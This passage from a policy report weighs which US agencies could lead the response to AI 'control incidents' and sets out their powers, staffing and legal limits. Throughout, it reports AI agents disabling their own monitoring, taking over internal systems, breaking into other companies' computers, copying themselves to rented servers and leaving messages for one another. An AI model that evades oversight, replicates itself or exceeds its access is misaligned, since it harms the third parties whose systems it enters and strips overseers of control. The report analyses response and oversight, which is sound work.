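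More money would help with the shortage of people. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* that no federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth the work needs. It wants Commerce to sponsor a national AI laboratory as a federally funded research and development centre, which the government funds but an outside body runs. Such a centre can usually hire faster and pay more than a government office, and it could give CAISI a reserve of specialists to call on in an emergency. But a contractor cannot exercise the government's powers, so officials would still have to give the orders.

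### When testers become enforcers

The hardest problem is that the powers a lead agency needs could damage the relationships that make an institute useful. A company that lets CAISI examine an unreleased model is showing it weaknesses that nobody else knows about. If CAISI could use those weaknesses as grounds to order a shutdown or start an investigation, the company's lawyers might advise it to show CAISI less.

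Aviation has faced the same difficulty. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and disciplines American pilots, began asking them to report their own mistakes and near-misses, but pilots were wary. Since 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, has collected the reports and removed the names. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This is good evidence that people report more openly to a body with no power over them, at least when the incident is minor and might otherwise go unnoticed.

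Keeping CAISI without formal powers protects candour less than the comparison with pilots suggests. Unlike pilots, AI developers are few, so removing the names from a report would rarely hide who sent it. They also know that CAISI is in the same department as an enforcer, the export-control bureau that stopped Anthropic's models. A developer that tells CAISI about a dangerous flaw today has to consider that the bureau might find out.

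AI companies have also been inconsistent about sharing information voluntarily. CNAS (2025) recounted that Google promised in 2024 to report publicly on its models' capabilities, but after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro the following year, it took three weeks to publish a brief document and more than a month to publish a fuller one. CNAS expected voluntary sharing to become less adequate as companies had more to lose from transparency, and suggested preparing a plan to make information sharing and testing compulsory if necessary. OpenAI's 29 days of silence towards Australia fit that prediction. In September, President Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, ABC News reported. The administration has not said how it will check whether they comply.

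For a serious incident, then, the loss of candour is probably acceptable, or at least less harmful than it looks. A company whose agent is loose on other people's computers has strong reasons to accept help, and a legal duty to report would apply whether or not it trusted the recipient. The objection is much stronger for near-misses and routine testing, which produce most of the warnings and are easy for a company to keep to itself.

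A government could have the institute diagnose the fault and give its findings to another agency, which would decide whether to order a shutdown. The institute's staff would then not have to threaten the people they work with, though the extra step would slow the response somewhat. If a shutdown order followed every worrying diagnosis, companies would still soon treat the institute as part of the enforcement system. The deciding agency would also need people who understood the diagnosis well enough to question it.

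Another option is to move some of the testing out of government. In July, six members of the House proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to have their security checked by independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, Reuters reported. CAISI could then spend less time on routine examinations and keep specialists free for incidents. But the auditors would need to share their findings with the government, or it would begin each incident knowing less about the model than it does now.

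A testing institute can also have a conflict of interest when it investigates. If CAISI examines a model and reports nothing alarming, and the model hacks a bank two months later, an investigator should ask whether the test was too narrow, whether the developer withheld something, and whether officials pressed for a quick result. CAISI would have a stake in all three answers. Its staff would still be the right people to help stop the agent, because they would know the model, but someone else should run the inquiry afterwards. AISI would face the same problem in Britain, where its parent ministry would also probably be leading the response.

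## Could CISA lead?

CISA could lead the response when an AI agent breaks into somebody else's computers, because it already does most of that work after ordinary hacks. It has far more people than CAISI, a 24-hour operations centre, and staff who help repair damaged networks. But it has little to do with what happens inside a developer's laboratory, and it couldn't help much when nobody's computer has been broken into. It also has about a third fewer staff than in 2024 and a heavy load of other work.

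### What CISA does after an ordinary hack

CISA's work starts when a hacked company calls or fills in a web form. On the form, the company states whether the incident involved malware, hacking techniques, an insider, or social engineering (tricking people into giving access). Mascellino notes that CISA can protect what a company submits from public disclosure. CISA staff then judge how serious the incident is and bring in the FBI if there is a criminal to pursue.

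CISA next offers the victim free, voluntary help. Its staff may give advice over the phone, examine logs and samples of malware, or travel to the site to find and remove the intruder. Large companies often hire a private security firm for this and use CISA mainly to learn what is happening elsewhere, but small companies may have nobody else to ask.

CISA also warns other potential victims. If one company's logs contain an internet address that the attackers used, CISA can share it with others without naming the company. Reports that look unrelated may describe one campaign, and only a body that receives all of them is likely to notice. CISA has warned companies about ransomware gangs in their networks before the gangs locked any files. The owners of the 15 systems involved in Anthropic's incident needed a similar warning.

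CISA coordinates with the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and hospitals. The government divides this infrastructure into 16 sectors, and CISA is the lead agency for eight. It can bring operators together to agree on what to check or disconnect.

Nearly all of this would also apply to a control incident. A hospital has to shut out an intruder, work out what the intruder touched and restore its own records, whatever the intruder's motive. The main difference is that a runaway agent usually has an owner who would be glad to switch it off, so finding that owner may be the fastest way to end the incident. Responders helping a hacked company don't normally call AI developers to ask whether the intruder is theirs. CISA could add that step with little extra work, provided it knew whom to call and the developers answered.

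### Fewer people and more attacks

The figures in the table come from Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*, published in June 2026.

| | Before the cuts | In 2026 | President's request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3,395 (September 2024) | 2,285 (March) | 2,865 funded positions |
| Annual budget | $2.87 billion (fiscal 2025) | $2.61 billion (fiscal 2026) | $2.49 billion |

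Even after losing many employees, CISA has about 75 times as many staff as CAISI. Its budget has shrunk much less than its workforce, so its immediate shortage is more of people than of money. At least 998 employees had quit, transferred or been laid off by early 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication. The administration also closed offices that managed partnerships with states, businesses and foreign allies.

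CISA is trying to hire. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, said that about 400 candidates were going through hiring or security clearance and that at least 600 more hires would follow, according to Sabin (2026), in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*. Added to the March staffing figure, these roughly 1,000 people would bring CISA to nearly 3,300, about 400 more than the president's budget request would pay for. Clearances are also slow. In September, about 250 people who had been hired were still waiting for the clearance they needed to start, according to Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*. The homeland security secretary told Congress in June that rebuilding would take roughly a year after the Senate confirmed a new director, according to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026). The Senate has not confirmed one,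 and the nominee, Palantir's security chief Mike LoSapio, faces opposition from both parties.

It is harder to tell how much the cuts have damaged CISA's response work. The five House Democrats who signed the letter wrote that little was known about this, and asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress' auditor, to find out. James Lewis, a former cyber diplomat, told McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, that if there was a point at which CISA stopped being functional, it had reached it. That is probably too strong, because CISA still answers calls and sends out teams. But in late August it stopped offering infrastructure operators six kinds of free security assessment, which it described as redundant. Lewis recalled water utilities with about a dozen employees, one of whom did cybersecurity in his spare time. A utility like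 that would need CISA most if an unknown agent turned up in its control system.

The agency is also short of AI expertise. Its chief AI officer left in 2025, and by the following May nobody had replaced her, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). CISA also did not get initial access to Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking abilities, though other agencies did. Responders can learn a good deal about an agent from its traces on a network, but they will find it harder to predict what it will do next if they have never used the model.

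All this coincided with a surge in attacks. On 30 November CISA published an advisory on "agentic offensive frameworks", tools such as Artex and Cairn that let a hacker describe a goal in words and leave AI agents to carry out the attack. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agency had responded to "numerous" incidents involving these tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure companies. CISA would not say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected. The Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture departments disclosed breaches that autumn, though some may not have involved AI. Private response firms were seeing 30% to 100% more breaches than a year before.

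In these attacks, a person chose the targets and told the agents to attack, so they are not control incidents. Still, they give CISA's staff practice that no AI testing institute is getting. Canadian officials described cases in which less than three hours passed between the choice of a target and privileged access to its cloud systems. Responders who have dealt with an agent moving that fast should be better at handling the next one, even if nobody told it to attack. CISA has also begun to turn this experience into advice. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that in December the agency urged organisations to contain such intrusions faster.

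The drawback is that a stray test agent would now look like another Artex attack. CISA's staff might clean up the victim's network competently but never ask whether an AI developer had lost control of an agent, much as Services Australia fixed the flaw in its Medicare portal without asking about the agent. If CISA had to choose, it would probably help a breached federal department before a private company that an AI laboratory had hit by accident.

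### The reporting law and what it leaves out

CISA has no general right to be told about incidents at private companies, but it will soon have a limited one. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022, will require covered organisations to report a major cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

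None of this applies until CISA issues a final rule. CISA published a draft in April 2024, then missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and a later target of May 2026. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and Mascellino found it still pending in November.

The draft covers organisations in the 16 sectors if they are too big to count as small businesses, and some, such as hospitals and communications providers, whatever their size. One security executive put the total at about 316,000 (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules*). The final number may be smaller because many commenters on the draft asked for a narrower scope.

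The draft would probably cover large AI developers. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, though AI is not, and OpenAI and Anthropic are much larger than a small business. The draft also covers companies that knowingly supply software or IT services to the federal government, which would include some smaller developers.

Most control incidents would not be covered, however, because the duty to report falls on the organisation that experiences the incident. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Hugging Face might have had to report if it met the size test, but OpenAI would not have had to report what its agents had done there. The act's definition of a cyber incident (6 U.S.C. § 681) also excludes danger to computers or information that is only imminent, which rules out most near-misses. An unauthorised payment through a working system falls outside the definition too.

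The internal takeover that OpenAI found on 5 July is a harder case. It might have counted as the "substantial" loss of integrity or availability that the draft requires. If so, the 72 hours would have run out on 8 July, three days before the first intrusion at Hugging Face. But OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the definition didn't cover the takeover, because a company's own agent, in a test on the company's own machines, was not acting "without lawful authority". CISA couldn't settle the question by adding control incidents to the rule, because Congress wrote the definition into the act.

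CIRCIA would be a clear improvement for victims. Under the draft, a covered organisation must keep its logs and other evidence of a reported incident for two years, which would preserve the victim's side of the record. CISA must pass reports on to other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours. If the government counted CAISI among those agencies, its staff would not have to wait nine days to learn of an incident, as their Australian counterparts did. CISA will be able to subpoena a covered organisation that fails to report. Officials can still investigate a reported incident, but they generally won't be able to use the report itself as evidence in an enforcement action, which should make companies more willing to send one.

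CISA would also need to change its reporting form. None of the categories Mascellino describes fits an agent that acted on its own initiative. A developer reporting its own agent might have to select "insider threat", which is a reasonable description but would mislead the report's first reader.

### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, proposed making AI its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency for cyberthreats to it. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* describes a sector that would include developers, their models and weights, the systems they use to test models, and the chips and data centres that run them. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, said CISA made the most sense because of its legal mission, its experience with eight other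 sectors, and its ability to coordinate across departments.

Designation would give developers access to federal services that are often free, including incident response, security software and threat intelligence. It would also bring CISA into regular contact with developers, so each side would already know whom to call in an emergency. That contact would help most with control incidents, and CISA badly needs it. One industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share information with at the agency.

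The proposal is mainly about protecting AI companies from attack, though. Its case for designation is that many other industries depend on a few models, so an attack on those models could spread widely. In a control incident, the rest of the economy needs protection from a system that an AI company is running. A sector's lead agency usually acts as the industry's partner, so designation could make CISA slower to confront a developer that was hiding something. Designation alone would also not let CISA inspect a developer's logs or order it to stop an agent.

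It would also take time. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expected a turf war, because every department would have to agree on the lead agency, and Commerce and Treasury already have larger roles in AI policy. He recalled attempts to create a sector for space meeting the same problem. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, thought CISA was well placed to lead but that the existing sectors were "all over the place" in how they functioned.

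CISA may be able to bring in AI companies faster through ANCHOR-CI, a programme the Department of Homeland Security launched in July. Hayden said that it lets CISA call ad hoc meetings quickly and lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. CISA could therefore add the main AI developers to the information technology sector without waiting for a new sector to be created. Kolasky thought it was still unclear whether the programme would work better than the arrangements the administration scrapped in 2025.

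The administration also plans an information-sharing centre for AI security, which would probably let AI companies exchange warnings and brief the government. Homeland Security would set it up with CAISI and the national cyber director's office, but Cybersecurity Dive found no timeline. Like the designation, the centre would deal mostly with threats such as phishing, malware and flaws in models. Developers could also use it to report their own runaway agents, if they were willing to share that information with competitors.

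### Missing from the task force

CISA was absent from the public plans for the Super Intelligence Force, although the Force is supposed to work with the infrastructure operators that CISA knows best. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts said the Force could struggle with that work without CISA. It would have to build its own contacts with thousands of utilities, banks and hospitals, or use CISA's.

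There was a small sign of this at a meeting on 12 November, when the Force discussed how to get infrastructure providers to describe attacks without fearing legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). CISA already runs a programme that protects such information, and the reporting act will add more protection. If companies don't trust these protections enough, CISA's staff would be the people to ask why.

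The absence seems to continue a pattern. In May, when officials were working out how to respond to Mythos, an industry source described CISA to Axios as "at the table, not in the game". Michael Daniel, President Obama's cyber coordinator, said CISA would normally tell policymakers how threats were changing and how industry was responding, but it no longer had the "bench strength". Part of the reason may be that Trump, according to a source familiar with his thinking, still associates the agency with its first director, Chris Krebs, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election.

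CISA still has some AI work. The Brennan Center noted that the June executive order made CISA, the Treasury and the NSA jointly responsible for setting up classified tests of AI models, and in October CISA helped write the practices for control incidents. The White House says it is taking a "whole-of-government approach". Even so, decisions have moved further from CISA. In November Jay Clayton, who already ran the Force, also became acting national cyber director. A former CISA official told Sabin that this could concentrate more authority over cybersecurity in the White House. A lead agency must be able to get other departments to act, and an agency without a confirmed director or a seat on the president's task force would find that difficult in an emergency.

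### Where CISA fits, and what victims need from it

The case for CISA leading is strongest when an incident happens on a third party's computers. In July, CISA could have warned and helped the owners of the four accounts that OpenAI's models got into, instead of leaving that to OpenAI. It would still have needed help from CAISI or OpenAI to explain the models' behaviour, but it could have begun protecting the victims before then.

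CISA has much less to contribute when the incident is inside a developer's own systems. There is no outside victim to help, and the developer's security team is probably better than any CISA could send. CISA's specialists would probably have treated the July takeover at OpenAI largely as a security fault, as OpenAI's responders did.

In a regulated sector, the case for CISA leading depends on whether the agent accessed a system without authorization. If an agent breaks into a hospital's system and corrupts its records, CISA has a clear role. If a stockbroker's agent places unwanted trades through an account it is allowed to use, there is no intruder to remove, and CISA's staff would know less than a securities regulator about unwinding the trades.

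CISA is fairly well suited to finding an AI agent that copies itself across rented machines, because it can tell cloud companies and network operators what traces to look for. Defenders find copies of ordinary malware the same way. But CISA's binding directives apply only to federal civilian agencies, so it would have to persuade the cloud companies to shut the copies down. It would also need foreign governments to get copies in their countries shut down, and it has closed the office that managed its relationships with those governments.

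The biggest gap CISA could fill is the lack of help for victims. The October practices leave victims exposed, as Parnes complained, but CISA already deals with many of the organisations the practices don't cover. CISA's newer advice on AI-driven attacks is for defenders, but it assumes somebody hostile is behind the agent. A victim of a control incident also needs to know how to recognise when an intruder may be an AI agent acting against instructions, which logs to save for the developer, and how to reach someone who can switch the agent off.

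A water utility with a dozen employees could not work out most of this alone, and it should not be expected to find the right person at OpenAI. CISA could keep a list of emergency contacts at the main developers, call them on the victim's behalf, and press for an answer. CISA could start doing this without a new law or a place on the task force.

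## Could defence, intelligence or law-enforcement agencies lead?

A security agency could lead if a control incident turned out to be an attack, or if an agent spread to foreign computers whose owners would not help. In most other control incidents, these agencies would have little authority to use their considerable skill, because their powers inside the United States usually depend on a foreign target or a suspected crime. These limits apply in different ways to the NSA, US Cyber Command, the FBI and the Director of National Intelligence.

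### The NSA

The NSA is much larger than any civilian candidate. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work at its headquarters in Maryland. The agency has classified computers on which its staff could examine a model that a developer would not want on an ordinary network. It also collects foreign communications, which may reveal that another government is behind an intrusion or has stolen a copy of a model. CAISI's staff could miss this if they had only an agent's logs to study.

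The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center began as the AI Security Center. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced it in 2023 to bring the NSA's scattered AI work together, according to The Record's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*. Schneier's *NSA AI Security Center* notes that it followed an NSA study that had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security problem. The centre's purpose is similar despite the new name. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page gives its mission as promoting secure AI in national security systems, which are mainly military and intelligence networks, and among the companies that supply the military. The page describes AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". "Doing the wrong thing" could include a control incident, but the page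 goes on to discuss attacks, thefts and damage, so the focus is still mostly on protecting the AI system.

The centre co-wrote the October practices with CAISI and CISA as an equal partner. NSA (2026) recommended them particularly to network defenders in the AI and cybersecurity industries, and to people who protect military networks and defence contractors. The NSA could also support CAISI's testing. According to The Decoder, CAISI's agreements with developers allow tests in classified environments. The NSA has far more experience with such environments than CAISI, a civilian centre with 30 staff.

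President Trump's June order gave the NSA a larger role. The agency must develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, and developers cannot opt out of the assessment, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. They may not learn the result. In August the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it wanted access to all AI models but did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary testing programme, according to DiMolfetta (2026). VandeHei reported in December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and occasionally slows them down.

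The NSA may therefore already be familiar with a model when it misbehaves. It also has some idea of what a strong model can do inside a network. According to Defense One (2026), Senator Mark Warner said that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". This was presumably a test, and the experience is useful, but it also suggests that a classified network is not a safe place to run a misbehaving model.

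VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the top models (attack or probe them to find weaknesses). That is plausible for hacking and code-breaking, but less convincing for control incidents, where someone has to explain why a model did something nobody asked for. A benchmark of hacking skill doesn't show why, since even a mediocre model might leave its sandbox if somebody left a network connection open, while a very capable one might never leave. Some officials argued in August that only CAISI had the right staff for testing models, and they were probably right for this kind of diagnosis.

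The NSA also has little power over private companies. A 2022 presidential memorandum allowed its director to issue emergency directives to the operators of national security systems, a power roughly equivalent to CISA's over civilian agencies. The NSA would therefore be an obvious lead if a faulty agent were running on a Pentagon network, but it could not issue such a directive to OpenAI.

Surveillance law restricts what the NSA can find out for itself. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (50 U.S.C. § 1801 onwards), it generally needs an order from a special court to target someone in the United States, and the court must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An American company's software running on a rented server in Virginia does not fit either description. Section 702 of the act (50 U.S.C. § 1881a) lets the government collect communications without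 individual court orders, but only by targeting foreigners abroad to obtain foreign intelligence. If the software copied itself to a server in Germany, it is unclear whether it would count as foreign.

Consent removes much of this difficulty. A developer can hand over the logs of its own tests, and a victim can invite analysts to look at its network. But the NSA might still face limits on how it used its tools. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that officials were finalising a classified contract that would let the NSA keep using Anthropic's products but bar use of the model on Americans' data. Such a term might prevent NSA analysts from running Mythos over an American hospital's logs, even if the hospital asked them to.

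### US Cyber Command

Cyber Command defends the military's networks and carries out operations on foreign ones. It shares a leader with the NSA. In his written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), Rudd listed both posts among the roles he would hold if confirmed.

Cyber Command's main advantage is that it can act on a foreign computer without the owner's permission. If a runaway agent copied itself to a hosting company in a country that ignored American requests, Cyber Command might be the only body able to remove it. According to press reports, Cyber Command did something roughly similar in 2020, when it disrupted TrickBot, a criminal network of infected computers, by sending the machines a file that cut them off from their controllers. The criminals soon recovered, and an AI agent that noticed the interference and had other copies running might recover faster.

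Cyber Command also sends teams to allied countries, at their governments' invitation, to look for intruders on their networks. In a control incident, these visits would probably be more useful than a secret operation, because the host government could help find and seize the machines.

One general runs both the NSA and Cyber Command, but they work under different legal authorities. Military operations come mostly under Title 10 of the US Code and intelligence work under Title 50. NSA analysts watching an agent on a foreign server therefore cannot simply delete it. Cyber Command would need authority for a military operation, and 10 U.S.C. § 394 allows such operations to defend the United States and its allies. Congress wrote that section with foreign adversaries in mind, and in 2018 it separately authorised action against cyber campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. An agent that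 escaped from a laboratory in San Francisco would not belong to any of these countries, so the president would probably have to approve the operation specifically. The analysts might also object that deleting the agent would end their chance to learn where its other copies were.

Inside the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act (18 U.S.C. § 1385) makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Under 10 U.S.C. § 275, the Defense Department must also keep troops from directly taking part in searches, seizures and arrests. The military can still lend equipment to civilian agencies and give them expert advice.

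The Posse Comitatus Act may be less of an obstacle than it looks. Deleting a stray program from a data centre with the owner's consent isn't obviously law enforcement. But if the owner refuses, Cyber Command would need legal authority to enter the data centre's systems, and it doesn't appear to have any. The act also doesn't generally apply to National Guard troops under a governor's command. Minnesota's governor sent Guard cyber specialists to help the city of St Paul after a cyberattack in July 2025, and a governor could do the same for a water utility that found an unknown AI agent in its systems.

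### The FBI

The FBI is a more natural candidate because it does most of its work inside the United States. It has more than 50 field offices, and its agents know how to interview witnesses and preserve evidence that a court will accept. A CAISI researcher may be able to interpret a log, but an FBI agent can go to the data centre with a warrant and copy the log before the rental company wipes the machine. The FBI also has staff in American embassies who can ask foreign police to do the same.

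The FBI's weakness is that it needs a reason to investigate. The attorney general's guidelines set out several levels of inquiry. In an "assessment", agents can check public records and interview people who agree to talk. They don't need specific facts suggesting a crime, as long as the purpose is to deal with crime or a threat to national security. To open a preliminary investigation, they need information or an allegation that a federal crime or such a threat may exist. To open a full investigation, which they need for wiretaps, they must have specific facts.

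In a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the FBI could meet these requirements on the first day, but it would find this harder once it was clear that nobody had intended the intrusion. When an agent disables its own monitoring inside a developer's laboratory, there may be no allegation of a crime, and the developer could decline to answer the FBI's questions.

If the FBI led the response, the developer's lawyers would often advise engineers to be careful about what they say, because anything an engineer tells an agent could become evidence against the company, and lying to the agent is a crime. Responders often need engineers to speculate early about what went wrong, and engineers who would do so freely with CAISI would be much more guarded with someone who could recommend charges.

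### The Director of National Intelligence

The Director of National Intelligence oversees the country's 18 intelligence organisations, sets their priorities and combines what they know. Jay Clayton, who holds the post, can put the same question to the NSA, the CIA and the FBI's intelligence staff and get one answer, which is valuable when nobody knows whether a foreign government is directing an AI agent.

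But the intelligence director's office has few people who could respond to an incident themselves. The defence secretary controls the NSA day to day, and the director cannot order a private company to do anything. In August 2025 the previous director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced plans to cut the office's staff by more than 40% and fold its cyber threat centre into other parts of it. The 2016 directive put that centre in charge of intelligence support after a major cyber incident, so the office may be less ready for even its existing role.

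Clayton is also the acting national cyber director. By law (6 U.S.C. § 1500), the cyber director coordinates the government's plans for responding to major cyberattacks. This is much closer to leading a response than anything in the intelligence post, although those plans are again for attacks.

### The case for security leadership

The best evidence for putting security officials in charge comes from a different kind of AI emergency. VandeHei reported that, from the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and their progress stayed secret for months. In December the NSA issued a public warning, sooner than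 even the companies had expected, and followed it with specific guidance.

VandeHei called this smart and proactive. The episode shows that developers will take alarming news to the NSA and that a security agency can warn the public. But no AI system had acted against instructions, and the companies had discovered the problem themselves and had little to be ashamed of. It is also unclear whether all of them paused. If a developer ignored a similar request to switch off an agent, the NSA would have no obvious way to enforce it.

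Speed is one reason to let these agencies lead. They have staff on duty overnight and secure communications, and they are used to acting before all the facts are in. CAISI has nothing comparable. But CISA and the FBI also operate around the clock, so speed is a stronger argument against a testing institute than against civilian leadership in general.

Secrecy also has benefits. Responders may need to handle model weights, or logs that contain instructions for breaking into unrepaired systems. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials worried China might steal the encryption research from the companies, and the same worry applies to evidence from a control incident. However, a civilian agency could borrow secure computers and still lead the response. In Britain, the NSA's counterparts got access to Mythos through AISI, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*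 (2026), so they could examine the model while the civilian institute dealt with the developer.

A civilian lead might also disrupt secret work that it knew nothing about. Defense One reported that the Commerce Department's June order restricting Anthropic's models threatened to interrupt some of the NSA's work with Mythos. A security lead would be less likely to make that mistake. But Commerce could have avoided it by calling the NSA first, so the episode is a stronger argument for requiring a civilian lead to consult security agencies than for replacing it with one of them.

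The most persuasive argument for a security lead is that nobody may know in the first hours whether an agent is malfunctioning or working for an enemy. If it is working for an enemy, losing half a day to a civilian agency could be harmful, and a security agency would be ready for that possibility. But it would also be in charge of incidents with no enemy behind them, and no foreign attacker was behind the best-documented cases of 2026. A civilian lead with an NSA analyst involved from the first hour would provide most of the benefit.

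### What secrecy can cost

Victims need prompt warnings, and security agencies sometimes have reasons to delay them. In July 2021 a criminal gang used software from the company Kaseya to lock the files of up to 1,500 businesses. The FBI obtained a key that would unlock them but held it for almost three weeks, partly because it was planning an operation against the gang. The gang disappeared before it took place. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told senators that such decisions were complex and that several agencies had made them together. The decisions may well have been complex, but the businesses would probably have preferred to get the key sooner.

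The NSA reportedly kept quiet for about five years about a Windows flaw that it used for spying, and told Microsoft only after somebody had stolen its tool. In 2017 others used that tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. An agency that learned of a new flaw from a runaway AI agent would face the same temptation to keep it secret.

Rules can limit these delays. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about serious cyber incidents. A company that wants a delay on security grounds has to apply through the FBI. According to *Cyber Incident Reporting Guidance*, a law firm's note on the Justice Department's 2023 procedure, the FBI consults other agencies and the department can then grant up to 30 days, with limited extensions. A security agency leading the response to a control incident would need limits at least as strict. Thirty days would still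 be far too long to leave a hospital unaware that an agent had been in its records, so any delay should apply only to public announcements and never to private warnings.

Critics have also objected to the secrecy of the government's AI testing. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to fall under the June order "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", Breaking Defense reported. On 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August, lawmakers criticised the White House's strategy as "ad-hoc" while it worked with companies on secret safety measures after models had escaped (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

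The usual argument for secrecy is that publishing details would help hackers and foreign governments. That justifies withholding a working method of attack, but not a description of how the agent behaved. Other developers could have searched their own logs for messages that agents had left for one another without learning anything about the flaw that OpenAI's agents used. Even VandeHei, who thinks the NSA's involvement is sensible, could not explain why the administration keeps its stricter oversight of models secret.

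Developers might also withhold information from an agency within the Defense Department. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's technology for any lawful purpose, and later designated the company a supply chain threat. The NSA kept using Mythos, Axios reported, and the contract that officials were finalising in May did not include the disputed wording. A company can therefore keep working with the NSA during a dispute with the Pentagon, but it seems less likely to volunteer an embarrassing near-miss to an arm of the department that had just blacklisted it. Developers also have foreign customers, some of whom would leave if they thought their conversations might end up in an American spy agency's files.

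There is also a risk that people who spend their careers looking for adversaries will see one where none exists. Suppose an agent rents the cheapest server it can find, which is in China, and copies its weights there. To an NSA analyst, this would look very much like theft. The definition of a control incident that NIST, NSA and CISA agreed on in October should help, but an analyst can't determine from the definition alone which kind of event has occurred. The developer's engineers might be able to, but they may not have the clearance to join the discussion.

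Foreign governments could mistake an American military response for an attack. Ben Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on AI, argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that countries often break into one another's networks for defensive reasons, but that the target cannot tell a defensive intrusion from preparation for an attack. If Cyber Command entered a Chinese company's servers to delete a runaway American agent, Chinese officials would see the American military inside their network and would have only the American explanation for why it was there. A call from a civilian agency would be much less alarming, but it might fail, and if the agent were shutting down hospitals, the president might reasonably decide not to wait for an answer. Cyber Command is therefore worth keeping as a last resort, but a civilian agency would be a better choice to make the first contact.

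### Clayton's task force so far

The Super Intelligence Force has existed only since October, and there is no public sign that it has run the response to a control incident. Clayton chairs it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). According to Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, Clayton has received mostly positive reviews in Washington for his work as chair, and the Force is concentrating on using current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly.

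This sounds more like the work of a regulator than of a spy chief, and Clayton's background may explain it. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and was later the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly influenced the president's choice, because Clayton oversees the agency. Both explanations could be true, but if the Force is doing well mainly because an experienced regulator runs it, its success is weak evidence for giving the job permanently to whoever is intelligence director.

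Clayton, the Force's chair, has at least been willing to speak publicly. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, Clayton issued a statement alongside theirs about the importance of cooperation. But the companies wanted to make that announcement. Clayton has not yet had to decide, at least in public, whether to warn the victims of an escaped agent when its developer would rather keep quiet.

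## Could sector regulators lead?

A sector regulator could lead when an AI system does harm in a business that needs the regulator's permission to operate. It can usually demand reports, inspect records and restrict the business without first suspecting a crime or a foreign threat. But these powers apply to the airline, carmaker or broker using the AI system, and seldom to the developer that supplied it.

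### Powers that come with a licence

The table lists the main federal examples and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use the state's roads.

| Regulator | Permission it controls | Reports it receives | How it can stop something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Aircraft, airlines and pilots | Serious failures and defects | Grounding aircraft by emergency order |
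| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | None, because carmakers certify their own vehicles | Safety defects, and serious crashes involving automated driving | Recalls |
| California DMV | Permits for driverless cars | Crashes and operating data | Suspending or restricting a permit at once |
| Food and Drug Administration | New medicines and higher-risk medical devices | Deaths and serious injuries linked to a product | Ordering recalls of devices, and requesting recalls of most medicines |
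| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Brokers and exchanges | Systems failures at exchanges and some large trading venues | Suspending trading in a stock for up to ten business days |

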